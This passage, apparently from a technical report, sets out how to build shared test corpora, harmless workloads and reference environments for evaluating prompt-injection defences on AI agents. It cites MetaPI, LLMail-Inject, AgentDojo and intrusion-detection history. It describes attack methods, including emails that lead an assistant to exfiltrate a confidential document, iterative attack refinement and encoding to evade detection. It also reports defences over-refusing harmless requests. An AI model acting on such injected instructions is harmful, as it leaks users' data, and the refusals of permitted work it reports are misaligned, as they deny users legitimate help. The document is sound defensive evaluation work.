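Wang and colleagues generated their attacks instead. Their software, MetaPI, starts from benchmarks that measure how well agents do ordinary work. It works in five steps:

1. It runs an agent on a normal task and records every action.
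2. A model identifies which data the task depends on, who owns each piece, and which text an attacker could change.
3. The model sets a harmful goal and a way to check for it. The software discards the case if an attacker couldn't place the text there, if the goal isn't harmful, or if no one could score it clearly.
4. A second model writes the attack text and revises it up to 12 times.
5. The software inserts the text into the original environment and runs the agent again.

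MetaPI started with 150 tasks from three benchmarks, which covered personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. It produced 183 attacks on 107 of those tasks, for less than 40 cents per attack. None of the eight defences that Wang's team tested gave both strong security and good performance on normal tasks. On the personal-assistant benchmark, for example, the defence CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent's score on normal tasks fell from 82.5% to 33.7%.

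MetaPI relies heavily on models to judge what is harmful and who has authority over what. When a judgment is inconclusive, the software admits the case, so people need to review the results before adding them to a shared corpus. The success rate also depends on which model writes the attacks. With a GPT model as the writer, only 29% of attacks succeeded because it often refused to write them, while three of the other models reached at least 50%.

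### Removing near-duplicates

Reworded copies of an attack are harder to find than exact ones. Before the second phase of the LLMail-Inject contest, the organisers had a model paraphrase the first-phase attacks. They used the paraphrases to set a limit on how similar a new sentence could be to an old one, and blocked entries that exceeded it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also grouped the contest's texts by shared wording. One method sorted them into 500 groups, and the 20 largest held 1,000 to 3,000 texts each. Another found 198 groups and left 92,615 texts, or about 45%, ungrouped. This is good evidence that the wording varied, but not that the ideas varied as much. Texts that used the same trick in two languages would share few words, and nearly all the texts had the same goal.

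Builders can also remove too many payloads as duplicates. An attack in visible text and the same attack in an HTML comment may have identical wording, yet a product might catch only one of them. Comparing results across several different products is a better test of duplication than comparing wording. If the products nearly always give two payloads the same result, the second payload adds almost nothing to a score, for the same reason that repeated runs add little.

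The safest course is to give related payloads a common group number and count each group once in the score. Builders should also keep each group together when dividing the corpus, for example into public and secret parts. The LLMail-Inject data includes an anonymous team number for each entry, which helps identify groups because one team's attempts tend to resemble each other.

### Labelling, and the attack types that benchmarks miss

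AMTSO's labels, such as attack vector and type of harm, help testers select cases, but two attacks with the same labels may need quite different defences.

Chang and colleagues give nine further ways to classify indirect prompt injections, each with two categories, and apply them to the attacks in nine existing benchmarks, including LLMail-Inject.

| Dimension | The two categories | What the benchmarks mostly contain |
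|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted or trusted | Often unspecified |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several that combine | One payload |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | Visible |
| Readability | Readable at once, or only after decoding or translation | Readable at once |
| Condition | Always applies, or only if something else happens | Always applies |
| Agent's state | One-off, or changes memory or settings | One-off |
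| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's task | Varies |
| Effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their contents | Varies |
| User's task | Disrupted or still completed | Varies |

The less common categories appear mainly in small benchmarks that specialise in them. Unreadable attacks are the easiest of these to add, because builders can encode payloads they already have. Attacks that change an agent's memory or combine several payloads usually also require changes to the environment.

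Chang's team also checked whether the benchmarks cover combinations of categories. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. The nine benchmarks together miss 19 of these (13%), including 15 of the 36 that combine two less common categories (42%). Actual coverage is probably worse, since a combination counts as covered if it appears in just one benchmark, whether or not the attack still works.

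The number of texts in a corpus is a poor guide to the range of attacks it covers. LLMail-Inject has more than 200,000 texts, but Chang's team classified it by its four scenarios because those determine the attacker's goal. This classification leaves out direct attacks by users, which AMTSO ranks first in relevance, so a shared corpus would also need AMTSO's labels.

Labels should describe what the attacker intended, and results should go in a separate field. For example, an attack may aim to steal a document while letting the agent finish its summary. If a weak model fails to finish the summary, the attack's label should stay the same, because labels based on results could change from run to run.

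Models can do much of the labelling, but they make mistakes where a category depends on judgment. For example, Chang's rules treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, and another team could reasonably disagree. In LLMail-Inject, the labelling model marked 13,796 of the 38,497 second-phase texts as unclear. Some entrants may have submitted harmless emails to see how the defences behaved. A tester who treated every text as an attack would record a miss each time a product correctly let a harmless email through. Builders can find many of these harmless emails by looking for "attacks" that trigger no tool call in any baseline run.

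### Confirming that attacks work

Under AMTSO's validity rule, a test case normally counts only if the harm can occur in the same environment when the security product is absent, disabled or set not to intervene.

AMTSO also separates active scenarios from inactive ones, much as malware testers do with old samples. A scenario is active if the harm still happens, or if the harness can safely imitate the attacker's servers and confirm the unsafe result. It is inactive if the harm can't happen and the tester can't meaningfully imitate it. An attack can become inactive because the address that receives the stolen data has closed, a tool no longer connects, or a new model ignores the instruction. A tester can replace a closed address with their own server, but if a new model ignores the instruction, they must change the attack or go back to the old model.

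MetaPI's results show how much difference the validity rule can make. Depending on the benchmark, 71% to 76% of its attacks reached their goal at least once during refinement, but 44% to 50% succeeded in the final tests without a defence. One reason may be that a single success was enough during refinement. Refinement also replayed the recorded task up to the point where the agent met the payload, while in the final tests the agent started afresh and could take another route.

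Wang and colleagues found that 50% of attacks on the personal assistant succeeded with no defence, so about half of these attacks would have failed the validity rule in a single baseline run. With Spotlighting, a technique that marks outside text so the model can tell it from the user's instructions, 25% succeeded. Spotlighting therefore stopped roughly half of the attacks that worked, rather than 75% of all attacks.

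Since models can respond differently to the same prompt, builders need a rule for how often an attack has to work. Suppose they admit any payload that succeeds in at least four of five baseline runs. A payload that works 90% of the time has a 92% chance of passing, and one that works 20% of the time has less than a 1% chance. But one that works half the time still has a 19% chance, so in a large pool of mediocre candidates, many will pass by luck. Builders can correct for this by running the admitted payloads again and recording only the new success rate.

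A model update can make a set of payloads useless. Chang's team ran 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024, on GPT-5.6-Luna without any defence. None succeeded, although Abdelnabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which 20% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against GPT-4o. Without a baseline run on the undefended model, a tester could have given every product a perfect score on those 40 attacks.

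The newer model was still vulnerable, however. Chang and colleagues had another model rewrite the 40 attacks so that they depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of the agent's actions. With no defence in place, seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. The sample is small, but testing with the original payloads had clearly made the model look safer than it was.

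Replays of the LLMail-Inject attacks show a less extreme decline, from a 58% success rate against GPT-4o to 23% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. The replay also presented the emails to GPT-5 differently, as tool output, so the change of model may not account for the whole difference.

A payload is therefore valid only for a particular environment. Testers can spot a payload that no longer works when it fails in the baseline, or when every product suddenly appears to stop it after an update. They should mark it inactive for that model but keep it, since it may still work on another. AMTSO suggests that such payloads may still be useful as harmless or control cases. They are questionable as harmless cases, though, because a product that blocks a real attack isn't making a mistake, even if the model would have ignored the attack.

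### A sample payload record

The invented entries below show how the attack on the email assistant might look in a shared corpus. A harmless marker replaces the attack text.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MAIL-0042, revision 3, group 17 |
| User's task | Summarise this morning's unread mail |
| Attack vector | Indirect content, leading to an outbound action |
| Carrier | Visible text in the body of one of twelve emails |
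| Attack text | ATTACK TEXT REMOVED |
| Harm type | Data exposure |
| Severity | High: exposes a confidential document to an outsider |
| Required tools | Read mail; send mail to outside addresses |
| Success check | The document's canary value reaches the tester's outside address |
| Origin | Written by a tester; no vendor involved |
| Last validated | 21 September 2026: 9 of 10 baseline runs, environment 1.2 |

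The identifier lets two laboratories confirm that they ran the same case, and the revision number changes whenever someone edits the attack text. The carrier field has to be precise enough for the harness to put the text in the same place. MetaPI checks that software can still read the surrounding data after the insertion, because a damaged file could make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to security.

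The severity field needs a published definition, or builders will rate the same payload differently, some as "high" and others as "medium". Testers can use the list of required tools to check whether the attack can run. If the assistant can't send mail to outside addresses, this payload will always be inactive.

The success check deserves the most care. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, about 7,200 undetected attempts made the assistant call its sending tool, but only about 3,000 had both the right address and the right content. Counting every call as a success would have more than doubled the number of successes. MetaPI counts an attack as successful once the agent requests the harmful tool call, even if the call never runs. This is reasonable for testing a model but would be unfair to a security product that blocks the call after the agent requests it. The sample record avoids this problem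 by checking what reaches the outside address.

Checks like this also avoid disputes over whether a judge model scored an attack correctly. Bazinska and colleagues did not use judge models to score their competition because players might have attacked the judge instead of the application. Of MetaPI's 183 attacks, 149 have a fixed check on the agent's tool calls, and the other 34 need a judge model.

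The origin field lets a tester recalculate scores without one vendor's contributions. The validation entry gives the environment and success rate as well as the date, because a date alone wouldn't show that the model had changed.

### Numbering versions

A published version should never change. If builders correct or withdraw an attack, they should issue a new version, list the changes and retire the old identifier. Otherwise two laboratories could run different attacks and report the results under the same name. The usual sign of this is a different number of cases, but an edit to an attack's text would leave the number unchanged. Builders can make such edits detectable by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters a single character.

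LLMail-Inject plans to fix only minor errors in its data and to release any future contest as a separate dataset. This keeps old results comparable, but nobody will replace the attacks that stop working. A shared corpus needs regular revalidation, and new versions when too many payloads no longer work.

Attacks built on other people's benchmarks may need new versions sooner. Wang and colleagues report that Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks MetaPI used, moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 in July 2026 and to 4.0 in August. The file a payload was written for may be missing from the next version, so the payload's record should also name the benchmark version.

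## Building the synthetic data and the harmless workload

A tester can't measure data theft without data to steal, or false positives without ordinary work for a product to interrupt. The builders of a shared set have to invent both, and they need evidence that products behave on the invented material much as they would on real material. Researchers kept using the best-known synthetic datasets in intrusion detection for a decade even though their builders never published such evidence.

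### Inventing the records

For the email assistant, builders have to invent a user, her contacts, several months of correspondence, a calendar, some contracts and a few passwords. For a coding agent, AMTSO suggests repository files, build scripts and placeholders for secrets. Its rule against real customer records also covers real credentials and payment cards. Attacks are supposed to succeed in the baseline runs, so any real data would leave the mailbox. It would also end up in the logs that testers keep for disputes, and nobody could recall it once the dataset was published.

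The records have to agree with one another. If the attacker's email asks for "the Harlow contract" and the mailbox holds three of them, the attack may fail in the baseline for a reason unrelated to security. Builders can avoid this by drawing up a table of people, companies and events and having a model write every email and document from it. AMTSO wants testers to document which fields are sensitive, and the table can mark those too.

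Invented values also need the right form. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, calculated from the others by the Luhn algorithm. SecureIQLab expects products to run this check before they treat a number as card data. If a fake card number fails the check, a good product will ignore it and the tester will wrongly record a miss. About one in ten random 16-digit order numbers passes the check by chance, so builders should test those that pass too.

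### Planting canary values

The contract's canary value could be in the line "Settlement reference: 7QK2-MVX9-TR4H". Twelve random characters from a set of 32 have about 10¹⁸ possible values, so the string won't turn up at the tester's outside address by coincidence. If each run uses a new value, the tester also knows which run leaked it.

A missing canary is much weaker evidence. The model may paraphrase the contract, revealing that Harlow will settle for £2.4 million but omitting the reference. The attacker then has what he wanted, but the harness records no leak. Builders can plant other invented facts for the harness to look for, such as the sum and the name of a negotiator. These are more likely to survive a paraphrase, but also more likely to appear by coincidence. They also help when a product redacts the reference and lets the rest of the contract through.

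An attacker may also instruct the model to encode the document, translate it or spread it over several messages. The harness should join everything a run sends out and decode common encodings before it searches, though it will still miss some disguised text.

A vendor that has seen the shared set could, even by accident, train its product to block any string in the canary's format, such as 7QK2-MVX9-TR4H. The product would then pass the test but let a real contract out. Canaries should therefore look like ordinary business data and come in several formats. Testers can check whether the product recognises the canary by having the user send the same canary to someone entitled to receive it, then repeating the request with an ordinary reference number. If the product blocks only the first message, it is probably reacting to the canary.

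Testers can also measure how many leaks the search misses by running the attacks without a security product, reading everything that arrives at the outside address, and comparing their count with the harness's. If the harness finds only 92 of 100 leaks, a product that did nothing would appear to prevent 8% of attacks.

### Choosing harmless cases

SecureIQLab's eight false-positive scenarios each resemble something that a product should stop.

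| Harmless case | What it resembles |
|---|---|
| Security training text about prompt injection | A prompt injection |
| Malicious text quoted for analysis | A prompt injection |
| Ticket, order and invoice numbers | Leaked credentials |
| A request to explain a system command | An attempt to run the command |
| Prompts in other languages or mixed scripts | A disguised attack |
| A 16-digit number unrelated to payment | Card data |
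| Workplace policies on harassment or violence | Toxic content |
| A summary of a very long document | An attempt to exhaust the system |

SecureIQLab counts a false positive whenever the product blocks, rewrites, redacts or escalates anything in the harmless workload. AMTSO wants reports to distinguish automatic blocking from requests for the user's approval, which interrupt the work but don't prevent it.

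The cases in the table are mostly texts, while AMTSO's examples are mostly actions that someone has authorised. For example, an analyst queries a database, an employee exports records in bulk to an approved internal destination, or a developer asks an agent to scan code for exposed passwords. A thief might do the same things, so the harmless case has to record who made the request, what that person may do and where the data may go. Testers should also give the product this information in the way a customer would, for example as a list of approved destinations, because without it the product can't reliably tell authorised actions from theft.

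Builders can write such cases in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, the agent exports the same customer records to the company's archive in one case and to an unknown server in the other. If a product blocks both exports or allows both, it hasn't distinguished the authorised export from the unauthorised one.

Harmless cases, like attacks, need baseline runs without the product. When a user submits a malicious email for analysis, the model may follow the email's instructions instead of analysing them. A product that blocks that email has prevented real harm, so the block isn't a false positive. Builders should keep only the cases that the agent completes safely in the baseline runs.

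### Detectors that flag harmless text

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measures how often detectors block harmless prompts about security. It contains 872 prompts chosen by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and another 600 that Shire and Kim wrote to resemble attacks. Two people separately checked a sample of 200 prompts and agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

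Their best detector, a small language model that they trained themselves, reached an F1 of 0.988 on an ordinary test. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless items in that test, but 31% of the public security prompts and 48% of the purpose-written ones. Shire and Kim also ran four detectors made by others, at their default settings:

| Detector | Attacks caught in the ordinary test | Harmless security prompts blocked |
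|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 18% |

The two detectors with the fewest false positives also missed more than half of the attacks. The comparison is a little unfair because they cover malicious or unsafe content more broadly, but it shows why a low false-positive rate means little on its own.

Shire and Kim couldn't solve the problem by changing the threshold on the detectors they trained. No setting from 0 to 1 kept F1 at 0.95 or more while blocking 10% or less of the public prompts. Their best detector usually gave scores near 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. In one training run, it gave 32% of the harmless security prompts a score of at least 0.9.

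Extra training on purpose-written harmless examples almost eliminated false positives on the purpose-written prompts, but not on the public prompts. A vendor could therefore tune a product to do well on the invented harmless cases in a shared set without helping its customers much.

Other tests give much lower figures. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, an older set of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. Among current guard models, LLaDA-Guard flagged none, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7% of the prompts with three such words. Granite did worst, flagging 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. NotInject is public, and its prompts may be easier than Shire and Kim's harmless ones, so these rates don't contradict theirs.

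*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false positives on 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts. Most of the flagged texts contained language resembling instructions, such as technical descriptions of system commands.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) provides the best evidence that individual words cause these errors. When harmless input had one word added that is common in attacks, refusals rose by 40–50%, while adding a comparable neutral word did not have this effect. This happened in separate guard systems and in models trained to resist attacks. The trained models also tended to refuse the second of two harmless tasks in one request, often more than half the time, though they could do the same task on its own. A harmless workload should therefore include requests with several parts.

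Some of these refusals come from the model behind the product. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) used 61 harmless samples to test defences that developers train into the model itself. One defence, StruQ, refused about 70% of the samples, including documentation on how "to ignore whitespace differences" when comparing files. A tester who put a security product in front of such a model and skipped the harmless baseline would wrongly attribute the model's refusals to the product.

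### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's assistant receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its product detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. It raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real:

share of alarms that are real = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 95 ÷ (95 + 999) = 8.7%

A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs hides this.

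| | Balanced test | Company's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| True alarms | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 10 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

Both columns describe the same product, and F1 differs only because the proportion of attacks has changed. Testers should therefore report the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately, so that buyers can work out the result for their own traffic.

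Plain accuracy is even less useful when one kind of case is rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) calculates that fewer than 1% of the submissions to the LLMail-Inject contest fully succeeded. A detector meant to flag successful attacks would be more than 99% accurate on that data even if it never raised an alarm.

For half of the company's alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a product achieves this, a tester would need about 3,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms. A product that raised no false alarms on the 166 harmless items that Li and colleagues used could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.8% at the same confidence level.

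The tester also has to say what counts as one input. If a product checks each of the twelve emails in the mailbox separately and wrongly flags 1% of emails, it will interrupt about 11% of summaries (1 − 0.99¹²), assuming the errors are independent. A vendor or customer could accurately report either figure as the false-positive rate.

False-positive rates on deliberately difficult cases need to be weighted by how common those cases are in normal use. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless items and 31% of public security prompts. If 2% of a company's harmless inputs concern security, the overall rate would be about 1.8%. For a security team, where perhaps half of the harmless inputs do, it would be about 16%. A shared set should report separate rates for ordinary and security-related harmless inputs so that buyers can apply their own proportions.

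### The DARPA intrusion-detection datasets

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for attacks, for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its researchers also had to choose between real and invented data, and *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) describes two plans for using real data that they rejected. Recording a working network under attack would have exposed private information and might have damaged the network. Removing the private information from recorded traffic would have meant examining every email, file transfer and browsing session, and the attacks they inserted might still have left artificial traces. Anonymising a real mailbox for an AI security test involves much the same work.

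The laboratory instead built a private network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and editing files. Some emails matched the word and word-pair frequencies of a sample of about 10,000 real messages, and others came from public mailing lists. The researchers copied web pages from thousands of popular sites.

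They launched more than 300 attacks over nine weeks of traffic. Six research groups used seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks to configure their systems, then tested them on two unlabelled weeks. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems found 63% to 93% of the attacks whose types they had already seen. They missed roughly half of the new attacks that broke in remotely or disrupted services.

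John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University examined the published record in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) and objected most strongly to the background traffic. False alarms come from harmless traffic, so the accuracy of the false-alarm figures depended on how closely the synthetic traffic matched real traffic. Lincoln Laboratory said its traffic resembled that of real bases, but McHugh found no published test of whether detectors would raise false alarms on it at the same rate as on real traffic.

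He gave several reasons to expect a difference:

- Real networks carry malformed packets and sudden floods caused by faulty software, which a detector might reasonably flag. He found no sign that the laboratory had included them.
- The four days of traffic he sampled averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. Since the laboratory reported false alarms per day, he thought the figure could be ten to a hundred times higher at realistic speeds.
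- The attacks fell into four categories of roughly similar size, although probes were by far the most common kind in practice.
- Most attacks hit a handful of computers. A participant could have reduced false alarms by watching only those, though McHugh accused nobody of doing so.

McHugh asked whether the artificial set-up mattered and answered "perhaps and perhaps not". He argued that the evaluators should have found out, for example with a pilot study, before anyone relied on the scores. He didn't show that the results were wrong.

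*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) later compared the 1999 traffic with real traffic from a university server and found artefacts of the simulation that could help a system detect attacks for the wrong reasons. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the data, most of the questionable detections disappeared.

A letter published by KDnuggets (2007), which is a second-hand account of Mahoney and Chan's work, describes the most striking artefact. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one. According to the letter, the counter was 126 or 253 in all the malicious packets and 127 or 254 in almost all the harmless ones. A program could have separated them almost perfectly by reading only that number.

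In *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies*, Mahoney reports that his best system detected 75% of new attacks at ten false alarms a day on the 1999 data. He calls this result misleading because the background traffic was simulated and his methods were sensitive to its artefacts.

According to the KDnuggets letter, researchers kept using the data for lack of anything better. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) still described it as widely used despite its known artefacts. A system tuned on this data could score well for years without its developers knowing how it would do on a working network. Builders of a shared dataset for AI security products should expect people to use it long after its faults are known, which is a good reason to look for faults before releasing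 it.

### Checking whether the data is realistic

Builders can easily check for giveaways like the packet counter by training a very simple classifier to tell attack cases from harmless ones, using only details that should reveal nothing. For the email set, these might be the message's length, arrival time, position in the mailbox and HTML layout, with the attack text removed. On 200 new cases, half of them attacks, guessing would get between 43% and 57% right about 95% of the time. If the classifier gets 75% right, something about how the builders made the cases is giving the attacks away.

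Results from a classifier that reads the attack text itself are harder to interpret, since attacks naturally use different words from invoices. Shire and Kim's simplest detector, which uses only words and word pairs, reached an F1 of 0.966 on their ordinary test, not far behind the best detector's 0.988. A product can therefore do well on the test with little understanding of the instructions in the text, though this doesn't prove that the data contains artefacts.

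Text written by models can also contain artefacts. All three detectors that Shire and Kim trained scored higher on attacks and harmless prompts generated from templates than on those from outside sources. Shire and Kim also had a model rewrite every harmless prompt in their main collection. If builders did this but left the attacks as people wrote them, a detector could succeed by recognising the model's style. To prevent this, builders can start each pair of cases from the same email and have the same model insert an attack in one and a harmless passage of similar length in the same place in the other.

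After removing artefacts, builders still need to make invented mail resemble real mail. They should include broken formatting, long chains of forwarded replies, automatic notices, spelling mistakes and messages in several languages, all in the proportions found in real mailboxes. The DARPA traffic should likewise have included malformed packets in realistic proportions.

The most direct check, which McHugh found missing, is for builders to compare products' false-positive rates on the synthetic mail with their rates on real mail. A willing company could run several products on its own mail, inside its own systems, and publish only the false-positive rates. People would need to review the alarms before the rates were calculated, because real mail may contain real attacks.

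The products' ranking matters in this comparison as well as their rates. On Shire and Kim's purpose-written prompts, the word-based detector had fewer false positives than their best detector (33% against 48%), but on the public prompts it had more (46% against 31%). A buyer who relied on the purpose-written prompts would have chosen the detector that did worse on text from real users. If products rank differently on the real and invented mail, builders should revise the invented mail before anyone uses it to compare false positives.

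## Building the reference environment

Testing with attack payloads and synthetic data requires an agent to run them on. Builders have to hold constant everything that could change what the agent does, and testers have to record whatever the builders can't control. The environment also has to prevent successful attacks from reaching outside systems.

### What to fix and what to record

AMTSO wants testers to document most of the items below. The entries show how builders might fill them in for the email assistant.

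| Part | Entry for the email environment | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent host | Name, version and settings of the assistant software | Another host may present emails to the model differently |
| Model | Exact version, and its supplier or the fingerprint of its files | A newer model may ignore the attacks |
| System prompt | Full text of the assistant's standing instructions | One extra warning about emails could act as a defence |
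| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit, reasoning setting | The agent may behave more or less predictably |
| Tools and permissions | Read mail; send mail to any address; full tool descriptions | Without permission to send mail, the attack can't work |
| Data | Mailbox version 1.2 | The document may be missing |
| Network | All outbound connections closed, with listed exceptions | An attack may reach a stranger |
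| Logging | Text the model received, tool calls, responses, network traffic | Nobody can settle a dispute |
| Reset rules | What the harness restores, and when | One run may affect the next |
| Security product | Version, mode, policy settings, position | Readers can't tell what the tester measured |

The last row differs for every product, so testers record it. Builders can fix the rest.

The harness has to shift the dates in the mailbox before each run, because the user asks for a summary of this morning's mail and the assistant will otherwise find nothing to summarise. Turning back the computer's clock instead is riskier, because encrypted connections to a hosted model or a product's cloud service may then fail.

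The logs need to cover more than what the user sees. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw by sending it a message containing a sample access key. OpenClaw displayed a refusal, but network captures showed that the sensitive fields had already been sent to the model.

### One case from start to finish

A tester might run the email attack as follows.

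1. *Restore.* The harness restores the mailbox, the assistant's files and memory, and the mail server. It then compares their fingerprints with the published ones.
2. *First baseline.* With the product off, the harness runs the harmless summary ten times and the attack ten times, restoring everything between runs.
3. *Protected runs.* The tester turns the product on, and the harness repeats all 20 runs.
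4. *Second baseline.* The tester turns the product off again, and the harness repeats the 20 runs once more.
5. *Reset.* The harness saves the logs, empties the attacker's mailbox and returns the product to its starting state.

The tester needs both baselines to interpret the protected runs. The table shows how many of the ten attacks succeeded at each stage.

| First baseline | Protected | Second baseline | Interpretation |
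|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | The product probably stopped the attack; its logs should confirm this |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | The product missed the attack |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | Something else changed during the test, so the result is inconclusive |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The attack hardly works here, so it shouldn't count |

If the product is easy to switch on and off, the tester can alternate protected and unprotected runs instead. A change in the model would then affect both kinds of run about equally.

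AMTSO expects testers to reset the conversation, short-term memory, local files, databases, tool servers and outside endpoints between independent cases. If the attacker's mailbox still holds a document leaked in the previous run, the harness may count the same leak twice, unless each run has its own canary value.

A full reset is wrong for some attacks. For example, a tool may be harmless when someone connects it and turn malicious a week later. A product may need a record of the original version to detect the change. If the tester wipes the product's memory before the tool changes, AMTSO wants the tester to report that the test didn't cover detection of such changes. Products that learn a customer's normal activity also need some harmless traffic before the test, and every such product should get the same amount.

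Testers can't reset the data a vendor's cloud service retains, so a product that receives a payload in the first protected run might recognise it in the second. Testers can look for this by running the cases in several random orders. If the results depend on the order, some state has persisted through the reset.

### A simple filter on four public benchmarks

Researchers already use several public benchmarks as test environments. AgentDojo simulates banking, workplace chat, travel booking and office work, and contains 949 security tests. Agent Security Bench has 400 tests, in which the agent splits a task into two parts and chooses tools for each. InjecAgent uses tool calls and responses fixed in advance. τ-bench simulates conversations with customers and originally measured only ordinary performance, not security.

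Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran a simple defence on all four, after adding data-stealing attacks to τ-bench. The defence consists of two filters between the agent and its tools. Each filter is a language model with fixed instructions, so nobody has to retrain the agent's model. It works like this:

1. The agent requests a tool call.
2. The Minimizer compares the call with the user's task and the tool's description, and removes private information that the task doesn't need.
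3. The tool runs.
4. The Sanitizer compares the tool's output with the user's task, and passes on a version without any suspected instructions.

The Sanitizer did most of the work. These are its results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent's model:

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Sanitizer | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, Sanitizer |
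|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69% | 0.00% | 83.02% | 74.09% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75% | 16.33% | 72.83% | 64.25% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.30% | 0.30% | Not measured | Not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.09% | 0.00% | 51.73% | 59.09% |

Bhagwatkar's team claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, but its own figures show that some attacks succeeded on two of them. On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer had already stopped every attack, so adding the Minimizer couldn't improve security, and it cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 58.41%.

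The comparison needed the harmless tasks. On τ-bench, a prompt injection detector also cut attack success to zero, but the agent completed only 6.9% of harmless tasks with the detector running. InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion, so a defence that disabled the agent would get a perfect score.

The perfect result on AgentDojo also depended on weak attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues strengthened the attacks on the workplace chat tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when an attack failed. They first used AgentDojo's existing attacks, then disguised the instructions as trustworthy information, and finally had a model revise each attack up to ten times using feedback from the defence. In total, 30% of attacks succeeded against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor, a defence that finds and deletes suspected injections. The published attack success rate against PromptArmor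 on AgentDojo was 0.47%, so the original benchmark had made the two defences look almost equal.

### How the environments distorted the scores

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo cases, the attack text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill that the user wanted to pay. The agent couldn't pay the bill correctly even if it ignored the attacker, so the benchmark recorded a failure that no defence could have prevented.

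Another AgentDojo task asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The scoring code checks that the colleague's inbox has gained exactly one message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. After the team moved the attack text and rewrote such checks, the undefended agent's completion rate under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

The faults in Agent Security Bench were more serious. Its software adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose it, then counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. Several of these tools do nothing harmful, so the Sanitizer left their output alone, and the benchmark still counted their use as successful attacks. Bhagwatkar's team attributes the remaining 16.33% attack success rate to this.

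When the agent could choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, attack success without a defence fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. About seven in eight of the original successes disappeared, and under AMTSO's validity rule, most of those shouldn't have counted against a product.

Agent Security Bench also measures ordinary performance badly. Each tool returns the same response whatever the agent asks, and the scoring code only checks whether the agent called the expected tools. Some models got perfect scores by calling every available tool at every step. The scoring code also ignores the order of the calls, so an agent could send a payment before checking the balance and still pass.

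The team released corrected versions of both benchmarks. It recommends its revised AgentDojo for future work and advises against using scores from InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench. But even the revised AgentDojo needs new attacks, because none of the 40 original attacks that Chang and colleagues tried worked on a 2026 model.

Builders could catch many of these faults before release by running three scripted agents that need no AI model:

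- An agent that does nothing should complete no tasks and carry out no attacks.
- An agent that calls every tool should score badly on harmless tasks. On Agent Security Bench it would score perfectly.
- An agent that follows the correct steps and ignores the attacker should complete every task, even under attack. It would fail on AgentDojo's overwritten bill.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) lists three main weaknesses in testing agents: vulnerabilities in the benchmarks, outdated material and uncertainty at run time. The choice of model affects the last two.

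### Choosing the model

A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers. Many customers use hosted models, so testing with one gives more realistic results. But the supplier can change or withdraw the model, and a laboratory may then be unable to repeat an earlier test. Testers can request a dated version if the supplier offers one, but the supplier still decides how long to keep it available.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it indefinitely. Builders can publish a fingerprint of its files and the software that runs it, though the model may still give slightly different answers on different hardware. The main risk is that the model behaves differently from the ones customers use.

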